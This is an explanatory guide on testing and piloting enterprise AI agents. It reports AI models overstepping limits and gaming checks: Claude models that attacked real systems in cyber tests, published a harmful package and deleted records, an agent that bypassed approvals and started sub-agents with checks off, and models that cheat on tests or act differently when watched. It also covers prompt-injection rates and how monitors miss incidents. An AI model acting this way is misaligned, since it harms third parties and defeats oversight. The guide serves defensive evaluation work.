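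To distinguish a 60% detection rate from an 80% one with reasonable confidence, the researchers would need about 80 planted requests in each group, or 16,000 decisions, and more if reviewers differed widely in skill. If staff who approved only consequential actions still caught nearly all the planted requests in the third month, approval gates could be the main protection for most business agents. If they caught only about half, companies would need to prevent agents from taking actions that could do severe harm, and rely on approval only for actions whose harm they could tolerate.

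## Whether models keep to their limits

People miss a large share of an agent's harmful requests, so the risk depends heavily on how often the agent makes them. A team can write a limit into the agent's instructions or build it into the surrounding software. Instructions are easy to write and can cover situations nobody thought to code for, but they work only if the model follows them. Before relying on instructions, a reviewer needs to know how often models break their limits and why.

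### Attacks, mistakes and overreach

Suppose the refund agent's instructions limit each refund to the price of the order. A customer asks for $45 and the agent pays $450. If hidden text in the email told the agent to pay ten times as much, the cause is an attack. If the agent misplaced the decimal point, the cause is a mistake. If the agent knew the limit but paid more to satisfy the customer, the cause is overreach, which means pursuing a task past a limit.

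The loss is $405 whether the cause is an attack, a mistake or overreach, but the three follow different patterns. Attackers look for weak points and return to the ones they find. Mistakes happen more or less at random, though an agent can repeat one very quickly, as when the cleanup agent deleted about 200 workloads. Overreach may get worse as models improve, because a more capable model can find more ways around an obstacle.

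### How often prompt injection succeeds

AI companies publish test results for new models in documents called system cards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated 1 September, contains some of the most detailed figures on prompt injection. One set comes from the security company Gray Swan, which collected attacks from public competitions and kept 1,804 that worked well across different models. The attacks cover 37 scenarios, in which an agent might leak private data, destroy files or send money. The table gives the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once:

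| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

Among other companies' models, Gemini 3.7 Flash had the best result, 9.2% after 15 attempts. Most of the others were between 24% and 53%, so a reviewer can't assume that one model's rate applies to another. The rate also depends on the job. After 15 attempts, Fable 5.1's rate was 4.1% when it operated a computer through the screen and 0.3% in coding.

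Changes to the test also affect the rate. Opus 5's rate after 15 attempts was 2.0% at release, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, but 4.8% in the September card. Anthropic had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to its report in the meantime, which probably explains most of the rise.

All these attacks came from a fixed list, and a real attacker can adapt. Gray Swan also makes an automated attacker that learns from its failures. Anthropic reports its results against Fable 5.1, along with a browser test that used attacks first developed against an older model:

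| Test | Attempts per scenario | Without injection safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, earlier attacker | 200 | 9.3% of attempts, 31 of 40 scenarios | 2.1% of attempts, 18 of 40 scenarios |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 200 | 56.9% of attempts, 38 of 40 scenarios | 12.8% of attempts, 36 of 40 scenarios |
| Operating a computer | 200 | 0.07% of attempts, 2 of 14 scenarios | 0.07% of attempts, 2 of 14 scenarios |
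| Web browsing | 10 | 2.6% of attempts, 10 of 110 scenarios | No attempts, no scenarios |

The coding figures come from a stress test and don't predict how often real attacks would succeed. The attacker trained on the same 40 scenarios that it then attacked, whereas a real attacker rarely has a copy of the target and risks detection with every attempt. But the figures show that a perfect score can be weak evidence of security. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported that an attack on Claude Opus 4.6 in a constrained coding environment had failed 200 times out of 200. By September, the stronger attacker could break all the newer Claude models in at least 36 of the 40 coding scenarios, before safeguards. No attack succeeded in the browser test's 110 scenarios, but that result is consistent with a true failure rate of nearly 3% of scenarios.

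All of the stronger attacker's successes against Fable 5.1 came through a different model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic uses separate filters to stop Fable 5.1 from helping with dangerous cyber or biology work, and an older model answers any request they block. In this test the filters sent about 64% of requests to Opus 4.8. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. That doesn't prove that Fable 5.1 would have resisted the others, because the filters may have diverted the most dangerous ones. A reviewer should ask which models can answer an agent's requests, including any used when the main one is unavailable or blocked.

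### From one attempt to a hundred

An attack that rarely works is still likely to succeed at least once if it is tried enough times. At a 1% success rate, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63). At 0.1%, the chance is about 10% over 100 attempts and 63% over 1,000. Sending 1,000 emails costs almost nothing, and an attacker can send the same email to 1,000 companies.

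Repeated attacks succeed less often than they would if each attempt were independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks on that older model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. Independent attempts would give 38% for ten and 99% for 100. The gap suggests that some scenarios are easy to break, while in others almost every attack fails, however often it is repeated.

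Fable 5.1's coding results show the same pattern. With safeguards on, the earlier attacker succeeded in 2.1% of attempts. If those successes had been spread evenly, it would have succeeded at least once within 200 attempts in about 98% of the scenarios, but it never did in 22 of the 40. A company's own agent amounts to one scenario, and the company can't tell from the average rate whether that agent is more like those 22 or the other 18.

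### Models that attacked real systems during tests

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Anthropic then searched about 141,000 records of its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. In September Anthropic added a fourth incident and a longer analysis of the first three.

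All four happened in exercises built by the same outside partner. In each exercise, Claude received a fictional scenario and instructions to retrieve a secret piece of text from a target machine. According to the prompts, Claude had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. As is usual in such tests, the models ran without the safeguards that block cyberattacks in released products.

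- Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful package on PyPI, a public site that supplies most of the software people install for the Python programming language. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. This happened in four separate runs.
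- An internal research model broke into accounts that had nothing to do with the exercise. It scanned roughly 9,000 targets, as reported by Alspach (2026), in *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack*.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it had tried to abandon its task and found no way to do so.

In July Anthropic regarded the incidents mainly as operational failures, because the models kept describing the internet as a simulation, but it has since changed its mind. Its researchers reran the models from points in the original records and edited the evidence to see whether the behaviour changed. Mythos 5 kept attacking when the edits made it clearer that the systems were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies of Mythos 5 that were shown single results from the incident, without the history, were much more likely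 to recognise a real system. Anthropic concludes that the model had interpreted evidence in whatever way let it continue, and calls this biased reasoning.

The other models behaved differently. After long testing, the research model wrongly decided that the internet was a complete replica. It stopped at once when it discovered its error, but in most reruns it carried on. Opus 4.7 recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 attacked much less often.

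None of the prompts listed the systems that the model was allowed to attack. Opus 4.7 was therefore partly mistaken about the limit and partly reckless in not checking it, and a clear written scope might have prevented this. A written scope seems less likely to work for Mythos 5, which kept finding reasons to dismiss the evidence in front of it.

Anthropic later built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in about 30%. The newer models acted only after stating that the environment was simulated, which was true, so nobody knows how they would behave on the real internet. Anthropic has kept testing for the problem. Its November system card includes a test of whether the model publishes harmful packages (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*).

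Other companies' models have done similar things. Meta confirmed that one of its models had entered another company's systems during a test, CNN reported in August 2026, and Google confirmed that Gemini had done the same, according to The Indian Express in September. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a test in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access and the model took unauthorised actions online.

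Security specialists mostly blame the test environments. In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos thinks the lessons of Anthropic's incidents are the same as those of OpenAI's, which he had called a containment story. The experts in *Anthropic AI Testing Mishap Underscores Need for Stronger Operational Controls, Experts Say* (Simmons, 2026) also emphasise operational controls. Anthropic agrees that proper isolation would have prevented its four incidents, but argues that Claude should behave well even when isolation fails. Containment matters more for a company that buys its models, because the company can fix its own network but cannot retrain Claude.

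### Reviewing the test environment

An intake review usually concentrates on what an agent will do once it is live. These incidents happened before release, in places that everyone believed were sealed off, so the review should cover the test environment too. It could ask for the following:

- Software inside the environment tries to reach an outside address before each batch of tests, and the batch starts only if the attempt fails.
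- The environment contains no working passwords, keys or payment details.
- The instructions list the systems the agent may touch and forbid all others.
- The agent has a way to report that it cannot finish the task, and doing so ends the run.
- An alert goes to a person if the agent contacts an unexpected address. Anthropic's runs involved 10 to 34 hours of active work.
- If a supplier builds the environment, one named person at the company still checks its isolation.
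- The company keeps full records, so that it can search them when another company reports a new kind of failure.

The records are hard to search. Anthropic's first search missed the records that contained the fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned 481 million records, used Claude to examine the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found no other case as serious.

Monitoring software can fail in the same way as the agent it monitors. Anthropic checked whether its monitors would have caught the three main incidents. Its new live monitors caught the behaviour reliably, and the reviewer in Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked two of the three. Another monitor, which read the models' written reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated. A monitor is safer if it compares each action with a list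 of permitted systems and ignores the agent's explanation.

### The Binance theft

In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. The Record reported in November that the FBI blamed North Korea. According to Futurism, Binance investigated and described months of preparation, including sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool.

People disagree about how much the tool mattered. The security executive Ori Segal argued in The Jerusalem Post in November that the tool was the only new element in the theft and that the other steps needed no AI. The tool belonged to Binance, so on this view we learn more from the incident about the AI systems that companies install for themselves than about hackers who use AI.

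A tool can be essential to a theft without doing anything novel, if it gives hackers access they could not get otherwise. Good behaviour by the model may not prevent this. A model that resists every injected email will still obey commands sent from a stolen employee account, because they appear to come from someone it should trust. An internal tool therefore needs the same defences as any other program that can be tricked into misusing its access (a "confused deputy").

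### Deleted databases and drives

Coding agents have destroyed real data without any attacker, as in the Replit and Antigravity deletions that GovTech Singapore cites.

The Replit case shows the difference between a rule and a limit. A code freeze is an instruction not to make changes, but the assistant could still write to the live database. If the freeze had also removed its write access, the deletion would have failed. In the Antigravity case, the agent needed permission to delete files to do its job, but nothing restricted it to the folder of temporary files. A cap on the number of deletions or a backup that the agent could not reach would also have helped.

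It is hard to tell from outside whether these were mistakes or overreach. An assistant that forgot the freeze made a mistake, while one that remembered it but judged its task more important overreached. Withdrawing write access works in both cases, so the distinction hardly affects the choice of safeguard, but it does matter for predicting later behaviour. A company that mistakes overreach for forgetfulness may expect a reminder in the prompt to fix it, and then see the same behaviour in another form.

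### The case for relying on the model

The strongest evidence for relying on models is how fast they have improved. In February 2026, attackers given 200 attempts at Claude Opus 4.6 as it operated a computer succeeded 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% with them, according to VentureBeat. In September, attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded in 2 of 14 scenarios, or about 14%. The attacks may have differed in strength between the two tests, but the drop is large.

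Models can also judge context in ways that code can't. A rule in code can check whether a recipient is on an approved list, but not whether an email to that recipient promises something the company will regret. Opus 4.7's response to clues about authorisation suggests that stating plainly what is allowed influences some models. Anthropic also found that Mythos 5.1, which is the same model as Fable 5.1 with fewer safeguards, ignores explicit constraints less often than Anthropic's earlier released models.

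Serious overreach seems to be rare in ordinary work. When Anthropic monitored its staff's use of the new model, it found cases where the model worked around safety filters or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. In a few cases the model started sub-agents with permission checks switched off. All these cases made up less than 0.01% of the monitored responses, and in each one the model was trying to finish the user's task.

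A company with a million such responses a month could still have up to 100 of these cases. Progress is also uneven. Mythos 5.1 is slightly more likely than Opus 5 to bypass human approval, and more readily accepts claims of authorisation it can't verify. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, reports injection results at least as good as Opus 5's, but Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison.

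Training can introduce new problems too. Some of the computer tasks in Mythos 5.1's training accidentally rewarded it for guessing passwords and other credentials, and related cheating then appeared in tasks outside that training. Anthropic removed the faulty tasks from later training runs. It acknowledges that nothing in its pre-release tests pointed to behaviour as serious as the July incidents. A company that buys a model is even less likely to find such behaviour in advance.

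A company can reasonably rely on instructions when it could tolerate the failure at several times the published rate and would notice it soon. Tone and decisions about which record to read next or whether to pass a case to staff usually meet that standard, but large payments, permission changes and the deletion of live data do not.

### What the refund agent's instructions can cover

If each malicious email has a 0.1% chance of fooling the refund agent, an attacker who sends 1,000 will probably succeed at least once. If the refund tool enforces the $50 limit, the first success costs the retailer at most $50. The greater danger is that the attacker then reuses the successful wording in every later email, so the 0.1% no longer applies. The hourly limit of $2,000 would still hold.

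An agent could also overreach less obviously, by splitting a payment to stay under its limit. Say a customer is owed $180 and the approval queue is long. An agent trying to resolve complaints quickly could send four refunds of $45, each below the $50 limit. The instructions should forbid this, but the retailer can't assume that they will prevent it. A refund tool that applies the limit to the total refunded on an order stops the agent, just as it stops a customer who splits a claim.

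The support team will probably test the agent by replaying old requests. If the test version of the refund tool has a working payment key, replaying one day's 1,000 requests could pay those customers again, costing about $40,000. Before the first replay, the reviewer should ask to see the bank reject a test payment.

### Incident reports that would separate the causes

Nobody can yet say whether attacks, mistakes or overreach do the most damage. The published cases are a poor guide because each cause comes to light in a different way. A theft is obvious once the money is gone, while the owner of a deleted database will notice the loss but may prefer to keep quiet about it. Overreach in a test may show up only in the records, so a company that never searches them won't find any to report.

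Comparable reports would need to contain at least these facts:

| Fact | What it would show |
|---|---|
| The exact limit, and whether a prompt or software enforced it | Whether the agent broke a limit or nobody had set one |
| Everything the agent read before the harmful action | Whether someone else's text caused it |
| Results of rerunning the agent with the limit stated more clearly | Whether it had misunderstood the limit or disregarded it |
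| The models and software in use, including any substitute model | Whether other companies have the same problem |
| The damage, and what ended it | Which safeguards worked |
| The number of similar runs that did no harm | How common the failure is |

According to TechSpot, the three incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July involved six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. That total counts every run in which Claude might have reached the internet, so the rate could be far higher among runs in which it had a connection and found it.

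Reports should also include near misses, such as a deletion that a permission check refused. Otherwise companies with good limits would appear to have well-behaved models. An outside investigator could classify the causes more consistently than the companies involved. Anthropic has agreed to let METR investigate its four incidents, with access to records from outside the period in question and to staff, who may share confidential information. If a few dozen companies accepted similar terms, reviewers could see which safeguards were most worth spending on. Backups and caps on deletions would be the priority if most incidents were mistakes, and keeping untrusted text away from powerful tools if most were attacks. If overreach were common, companies would need to spend more on isolation and on software that enforces the scope of each task.

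## What tests must show before a pilot

Until companies publish comparable incident reports, each team has to find out for itself how its agent fails. The best time to do so is before the agent has real users or working credentials, because a wrong refund in a test environment costs nothing. Reviewers should decide at intake which tests the agent must pass, before anyone has built something they are keen to release.

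### What to test

IMDA recommends testing four things: whether the agent completes its task, whether it follows company procedure, whether it calls the right tools with the right inputs in the right order, and how it handles errors and unusual cases. An agent that reads strangers' emails also needs tests with hidden instructions, and the team should test its controls separately from the model. The retailer could plan these tests for a refund agent that may pay up to $50 without approval:

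| What to test | Example | Result that blocks the pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Task success | A customer reports a broken lamp and sends a photograph | The agent decides more than 2% of sampled requests wrongly |
| Policy | A customer writes three days after the deadline | The agent invents an exception |
| Tool use | A payment times out and the agent tries again | The customer gets two refunds |
| Injected instructions | Hidden text asks for another customer's address | The address appears in a reply |
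| Stopping and escalation | A refund needs approval and no approver is available | The agent pays anyway |
| Controls | An engineer sends the refund tool an unapproved request for $51 | The tool pays |

Most of these results should block the pilot even if they happen only once. The team should write them down in advance, because after months of work it may be tempted to call a serious failure minor. A good average score doesn't make up for them. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) leaves safety out of its overall score because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1% could still have a good average.

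IMDA describes a case study in which Google and several Singapore government agencies tested computer use agents on three public-sector jobs. One agent, which helped citizens apply for social assistance, was supposed to leave out irrelevant personal details but included them in a significant number of cases. The testers had recorded its reasoning at each step, and found that it sometimes considered the details relevant and sometimes assumed that it had to pass on everything it had been given. A clearer instruction might fix either problem, but each would need different wording. IMDA warns elsewhere that a model's written reasoning may not reflect the real cause of its actions, so the team would have to test the new instruction too.

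Another agent tested the safety of other organisations' chatbots, so it had to read whatever they wrote. Its testers built a malicious chatbot that put instructions in its answers, and in some runs the agent followed them and opened web addresses. The refund agent's testers should likewise hide instructions in everything the agent reads from customers, including photographs and gift messages.

### Building the first test set

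Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from January 2026, recommends starting with 20 to 50 simple test cases taken from real failures. This is enough at first because early changes to an agent tend to have large effects. Teams often put off testing because they think they need hundreds of cases.

Before the agent is built, the support team can draw test cases from its own past failures, such as refunds that managers later reversed, complaints, and messages that several people read before anyone could answer. It can find more in reports about other agents. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* has 3,607 reports from users, of which a model labelled 43.4% as overeagerness and 17.2% as destructive actions. Nobody has verified the reports, and people rarely post about an agent that behaved well, so these percentages are not failure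 rates. The reports are still a reason to test whether an agent that is asked about an order also cancels it.

Each test case needs a correct answer. Anthropic considers a case good if two experts would independently reach the same verdict. If two experienced members of staff disagree about whether a scratched table qualifies for a refund, the retailer should clarify its policy before testing an agent on it. The team can't just copy the original staff decisions, because some of them were wrong. The test set also needs both cases where the right answer is to refuse and cases where it is to pay, because an agent that refused everyone would get a perfect score on a set made up entirely of fraud.

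Even researchers' tests contain many mistakes. Rabanser and colleagues left out 24 of the 50 airline tasks in a well-known customer service benchmark because an earlier check had found errors in them. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, partly because the grading software marked 96.12 wrong when the listed answer was 96.124991. After Anthropic fixed such faults and gave the model a less restrictive harness, the score rose to 95%. A team should therefore read the records of individual runs, including successful ones, before trusting a score.

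Difficult cases are good for finding faults but give a misleading error rate, because most customers don't send difficult requests. To estimate the rate, the retailer needs a separate random sample of a few hundred ordinary requests.

### Grading the final state

An agent can report that it has booked a flight when the airline's database contains no reservation, so Anthropic advises checking the database. Another reason not to rely on the agent's report is the UK AI Security Institute's finding that all five models it tested cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

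*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced a customer service test that works this way. A model plays the customer, and the agent can look up and change orders. At the end, software compares the database with the only correct final state and checks that the agent gave the customer the necessary facts. The retailer's version would check for one refund, of the right amount, to the original card, with no other changes.

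Tests need to check for changes beyond the one requested. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test in which an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. The agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using. A grader that measured only free space would have passed it.

An agent can also reach the correct final state after skipping a required step. Yao and colleagues note that an agent could process a return without asking the customer to confirm it, which would break the shop's policy but leave the database correct. Anthropic advises against requiring an exact sequence of tool calls, because agents often find valid routes that the designers did not expect. But its sample test for a refund requires the agent to verify the customer's identity, refund no more than $100 and send a confirmation. A team can test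 for the steps that its policy requires and leave the rest to the agent.

A test can fail an agent for a result that some people would consider good. In one flight-booking test, Claude Opus 4.5 failed because it used a loophole in the airline's policy, though Anthropic thinks its solution was better for the customer. An airline might agree with the failing grade, since the loophole would cost it money. The retailer should decide whether its agent may use gaps in the refund policy to a customer's advantage, and include a few of those gaps in the tests.

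### Attempting forbidden actions

Suppose a tester emails the refund agent to demand $5,000 and the agent refuses. This is a good sign about the model but no evidence that the refund tool has a limit, because the tool never received the request. To test the limit, an engineer has to bypass the model and send forbidden requests straight to the tool:

- an unapproved refund of $50.01
- four refunds of $45 on one order
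- a refund on somebody else's order
- several refunds at the same moment, when the hourly allowance is almost gone
- another refund from a new session, in case the count restarts
- a refund above the limit while the approval system is offline
- any refund after the agent's owner has switched refunds off.

The tool should reject and record every attempted payment that would break a limit. The engineer should then send an ordinary refund, because a tool that rejected everything would pass all the other tests.

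Tests of a control enforced in code can prove more than tests of the model. Code that rejects $50.01 once will normally reject it every time, unless someone changes the code or simultaneous requests interfere with one another. A few dozen well-chosen attempts can therefore give good evidence about whether the control works. A model may refuse a request on one run and agree to it on the next, so similar confidence in the model could take thousands of tests.

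Limits on data access also need tests through the agent, because an answer can reveal information indirectly. IMDA describes how the consultancy Knovel Engineering tested an internal assistant at City Developments Limited, a Singapore property company, using seven accounts and four kinds of business data. The testers logged in with restricted accounts and approached forbidden subjects indirectly, for example by asking about a hotel's revenue from an account that covered only property data. They compared the answers with those that authorised users received, because they could not otherwise tell a leaked figure from one the model had made up. They also gave the assistant partly correct guesses about its hidden instructions to see whether it would correct them.

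### Succeeding every time

An agent may handle a request correctly on Monday and fail on an identical one on Tuesday. The formula for the steps of a run also works for repeated trials: if each succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that all k succeed is pᵏ. At a 95% success rate, that is about 66% for eight trials (0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66). Yao and colleagues introduced a measure of this for agents, pass^k ("pass hat k"). If a team runs one case n times and the agent succeeds c times, the estimate for that case is

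C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. With 8 successes in 10 runs, the estimate for three successes in a row is 56/120, or about 47%. The team then averages the estimates for all its cases.

A similar measure, pass@k, is the chance of at least one success in k trials. It suits work such as drafting a slogan, where someone can pick the best of several attempts, but not issuing refunds. The two measures can differ widely. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports that agents solved about 78% of tasks at least once in ten runs, but only about 36% every time. In *CoworkerBench* (2026), a test of everyday office work, the best agent solved 84% of tasks at least once in three runs and 50% every time. In 16 of the 32 tasks it solved on some runs but not others, a failed run did something the task prohibited. In one task, some runs made an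 advertiser an offer that nobody had approved.

Averages can also hide which cases are unreliable. In the original τ-bench experiments, GPT-4o succeeded on about 61% of retail tasks in a single run and on about 25% in all eight runs. If every task had been equally hard, the second figure would have been about 2% (0.61⁸ ≈ 0.02), so the model must have been very reliable on some tasks and poor on others. A retailer that found the same pattern could let its agent handle damaged goods, say, if it did so reliably, and leave exchanges to staff.

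*Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) distinguishes between repeating one case ten times and trying ten different cases of the same type. Trying different cases is closer to what a business needs, since customers' emails vary. At 1,000 requests a day, an agent with a 95% success rate would fail about 50 times a day, and that number is more useful to the retailer than the near-zero chance of a perfect day. Repeating single cases is still useful for finding those where the agent gives inconsistent results.

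Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released over 24 months, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy. The models usually coped when the researchers deliberately made tools fail, but many did worse when a request was reworded. A test set should therefore include different wordings of the same request, such as "cancel my subscription" and "end my plan". The most common violation in the customer service tests was a wrong charge or refund. The researchers used only two benchmarks and one harness for each, and newer models may do better.

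### What a clean record proves

Suppose the agent passes every test. The earlier estimate that 300 clean refunds point to an error rate below 1% is one case of a general rule. For n independent trials, the rule finds the failure rate p that would still produce a clean record 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p this gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and the result is a 95% upper bound. For the retailer's 1,000 requests a day:

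| Tests without a failure | Failure rate could still be | Failures a day |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6% | 60 |
| 300 | 1% | 10 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 every ten days |

Even if the agent passes all 300 refund tests, it could still make ten wrong decisions a day. A single failure would raise the upper bound on the error rate to about 1.6%.

The rule works only if the tests resemble real requests and are independent. Running 30 emails ten times each doesn't count as 300 independent tests, because the agent may handle those 30 well and fail on others. The rule also doesn't cover attacks, because an attacker doesn't pick emails at random.

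### Agents that cheat

An agent can also pass a test by cheating, which researchers call reward hacking: it satisfies the checks without doing the job. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the company launched in December 2026, measures how often agents do this on ordinary tasks. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Among 20 models, the scores ranged from 0.8% to 62.8%:

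| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Faisal reports a range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5's score, so the order of the best models is uncertain, but chance can't explain the gap between the top and bottom models. Two Google models scored far apart, so a developer's name is a poor guide to a model's score. Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers, but it pays for its public ones itself under a written policy on conflicts of interest. The refund agent's own rate could be quite different because its tools offer other shortcuts.

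Cheating can inflate a test score. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. The models passed 41.5% of the time on average, but only 26.1% of the time without cheating. Some searched the internet for published solutions, and others read the answer from the test software's files. A strict warning reduced cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more when warned. Models probably cheat more on puzzles with a hidden answer than in customer service.

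A team can count some kinds of cheating automatically. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants detectable shortcuts in test tasks, so software can record when an agent takes one and nobody has to judge its motives. The retailer could give the test version of its agent a way to mark a complaint as resolved without answering it. This would measure only how often the agent uses that shortcut, so the team would still have to read some of the records to find other shortcuts.

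Agents that work together need to be tested together. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. When agents were free to pass visible tests in any way and had no earlier work to look at, 33% cheated. Among those that saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated. If several refund agents share a record of past cases, the team should remove bad examples from it as well as correcting them.

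### When a model recognises the test

Some models behave differently when they detect a test. The newer Claude models that acted harmfully in Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident did so only after stating that it was a simulation, so that test may exaggerate the danger. A model might also behave better because it suspects that someone is watching, which would make it look safer than it is. A score alone can't show which of these is happening.

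The team can make its tests harder for the agent to recognise by using old emails with plausible replacement names instead of messages from "Test User", and by giving the dummy payment tool the same name as the real one. It can also search the agent's written reasoning for mentions of a test and compare those runs with the others, although a model might recognise a test without mentioning it. IMDA recommends environments that closely mirror real use, but warns against giving agents access to real systems too early. The intrusions during Anthropic's tests show the danger of early access. The safest test setup uses realistic data and has no working connection to outside systems.

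Realistic tests can still measure the wrong thing. *DEMM-Bench* (2026) cites a review by David Rein in which software maintainers examined 296 AI-written changes. Their approval rate was about 24 percentage points below the automated test score, so they would have rejected some code that passed the tests.

### Proof first or learning from use

People disagree about how much a company should prove before it lets an agent deal with customers. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that companies set minimum scores for consistency and safety before moving an agent from a sandboxed pilot to full use, much as an aircraft must be certified before it enters service. Failures in a sandbox hurt nobody, but releasing an untested agent makes customers part of an experiment they never agreed to. A company may also find it hard to withdraw a product that people have started to rely on.

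Others think that only use reveals the important risks. Testers can check only for failures they have thought of, and customers do things that testers don't expect. IMDA notes that some failures, especially in systems with several agents, may appear only over time and under realistic conditions. Many companies already work this way, including the teams Pan and colleagues interviewed that had no fixed test set. Rare failures are also hard to rule out by testing. To show that a failure happens less than once in 100,000 requests, a company would need about 300,000 independent tests without a failure, and a new model could make the results out of date within weeks.

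The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Rabanser and colleagues consider good scores necessary but not sufficient, and warn that companies could use them to justify releasing an agent too early. Anthropic values live monitoring because it shows how real users behave, but admits that problems reach those users before the company learns of them.

The severity of a possible failure should decide whether a team can learn about it during the pilot or must prevent it beforehand. A retailer can afford a few wrong $40 refunds, so it can learn about those during the pilot. It can't accept even one leak of its whole customer database, and no practical number of tests would show that a model with access to the database will never leak it. The retailer therefore has to remove that access before the pilot and test that the removal works.

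The remaining disagreement is about how well tests predict live failures. Companies could help settle it by publishing each agent's failure rate in tests next to its failure rate in the first month of use. If the two usually matched, passing a good test would justify a wider release. If live rates were often several times higher, companies should keep first releases very small, even if test scores are good.

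### Replay, shadow running and a small pilot

A company can gather evidence in stages, each slightly riskier than the last. It starts by replaying past cases with a dummy payment tool. The company already knows how these cases turned out, including which customers later complained. But past customers can't answer the agent's questions, so replay works best for requests that need only one reply.

The next stage is shadow running. The agent receives the same live requests as staff, but the software records the actions it proposes without carrying them out. Staff decide each case without seeing the agent's proposal. Over ten days the retailer would collect 10,000 pairs of decisions. If 4% differed, a senior colleague who didn't know which decision came from the agent could settle the 400 disagreements in about 20 hours, at three minutes each. Someone should also check a sample of the agreements,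 since the agent and the staff could both be wrong. Customers never see the agent's replies during shadow running, so nobody learns how they would react.

IMDA suggests limiting who can use a first release, which tools it has or which systems it can reach. GovTech Singapore limited all three in October 2025, when it introduced two coding assistants, Windsurf and GitHub Copilot's agent mode. Only its own employees could use them, and only on non-critical systems with less sensitive data. The assistants could not connect to external tools. GovTech added Claude Code in April 2026.

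The retailer could give its agent 50 randomly chosen requests a day, each for $50 or less, limiting payouts to $2,500 a day. Staff would check every decision, and the pilot would reach 300 cases in six days. The checks have to be good, because missed errors make the agent look more accurate than it is. If a checker finds only 60% of wrong decisions, the upper bound on the error rate after 300 cases with no errors found is 3/(300 × 0.6), or about 1.7% instead of 1%. Two such checkers reviewing each case independently would find 84% of wrong decisions, which would lower the bound to about 1.2%.

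The team should agree in advance when to stop, and name a person who can do it without asking permission:

- Stop at once if the agent sends one customer's data to another, pays anyone but the buyer or gets round an approval.
- Stop if eight of the first 300 decisions turn out to be wrong.
- Pause if staff fall behind with the checks.
- Pause if the model, the prompt or a tool changes, and repeat the earlier tests.
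- End the pilot after 300 cases unless the reviewers approve an extension.

The limit of eight allows for bad luck. An agent with a true error rate of 1% would reach it about 1% of the time, while one with a rate of 4% would reach it more than 90% of the time. But staying under the limit is not enough to justify a wider release. An agent that made three wrong decisions in 300 could still have a true error rate of about 2.6%. If the retailer receives 800 such requests a day, that would mean about 21 wrong decisions a day. The retailer should work out what those would cost before giving the agent more of the work.
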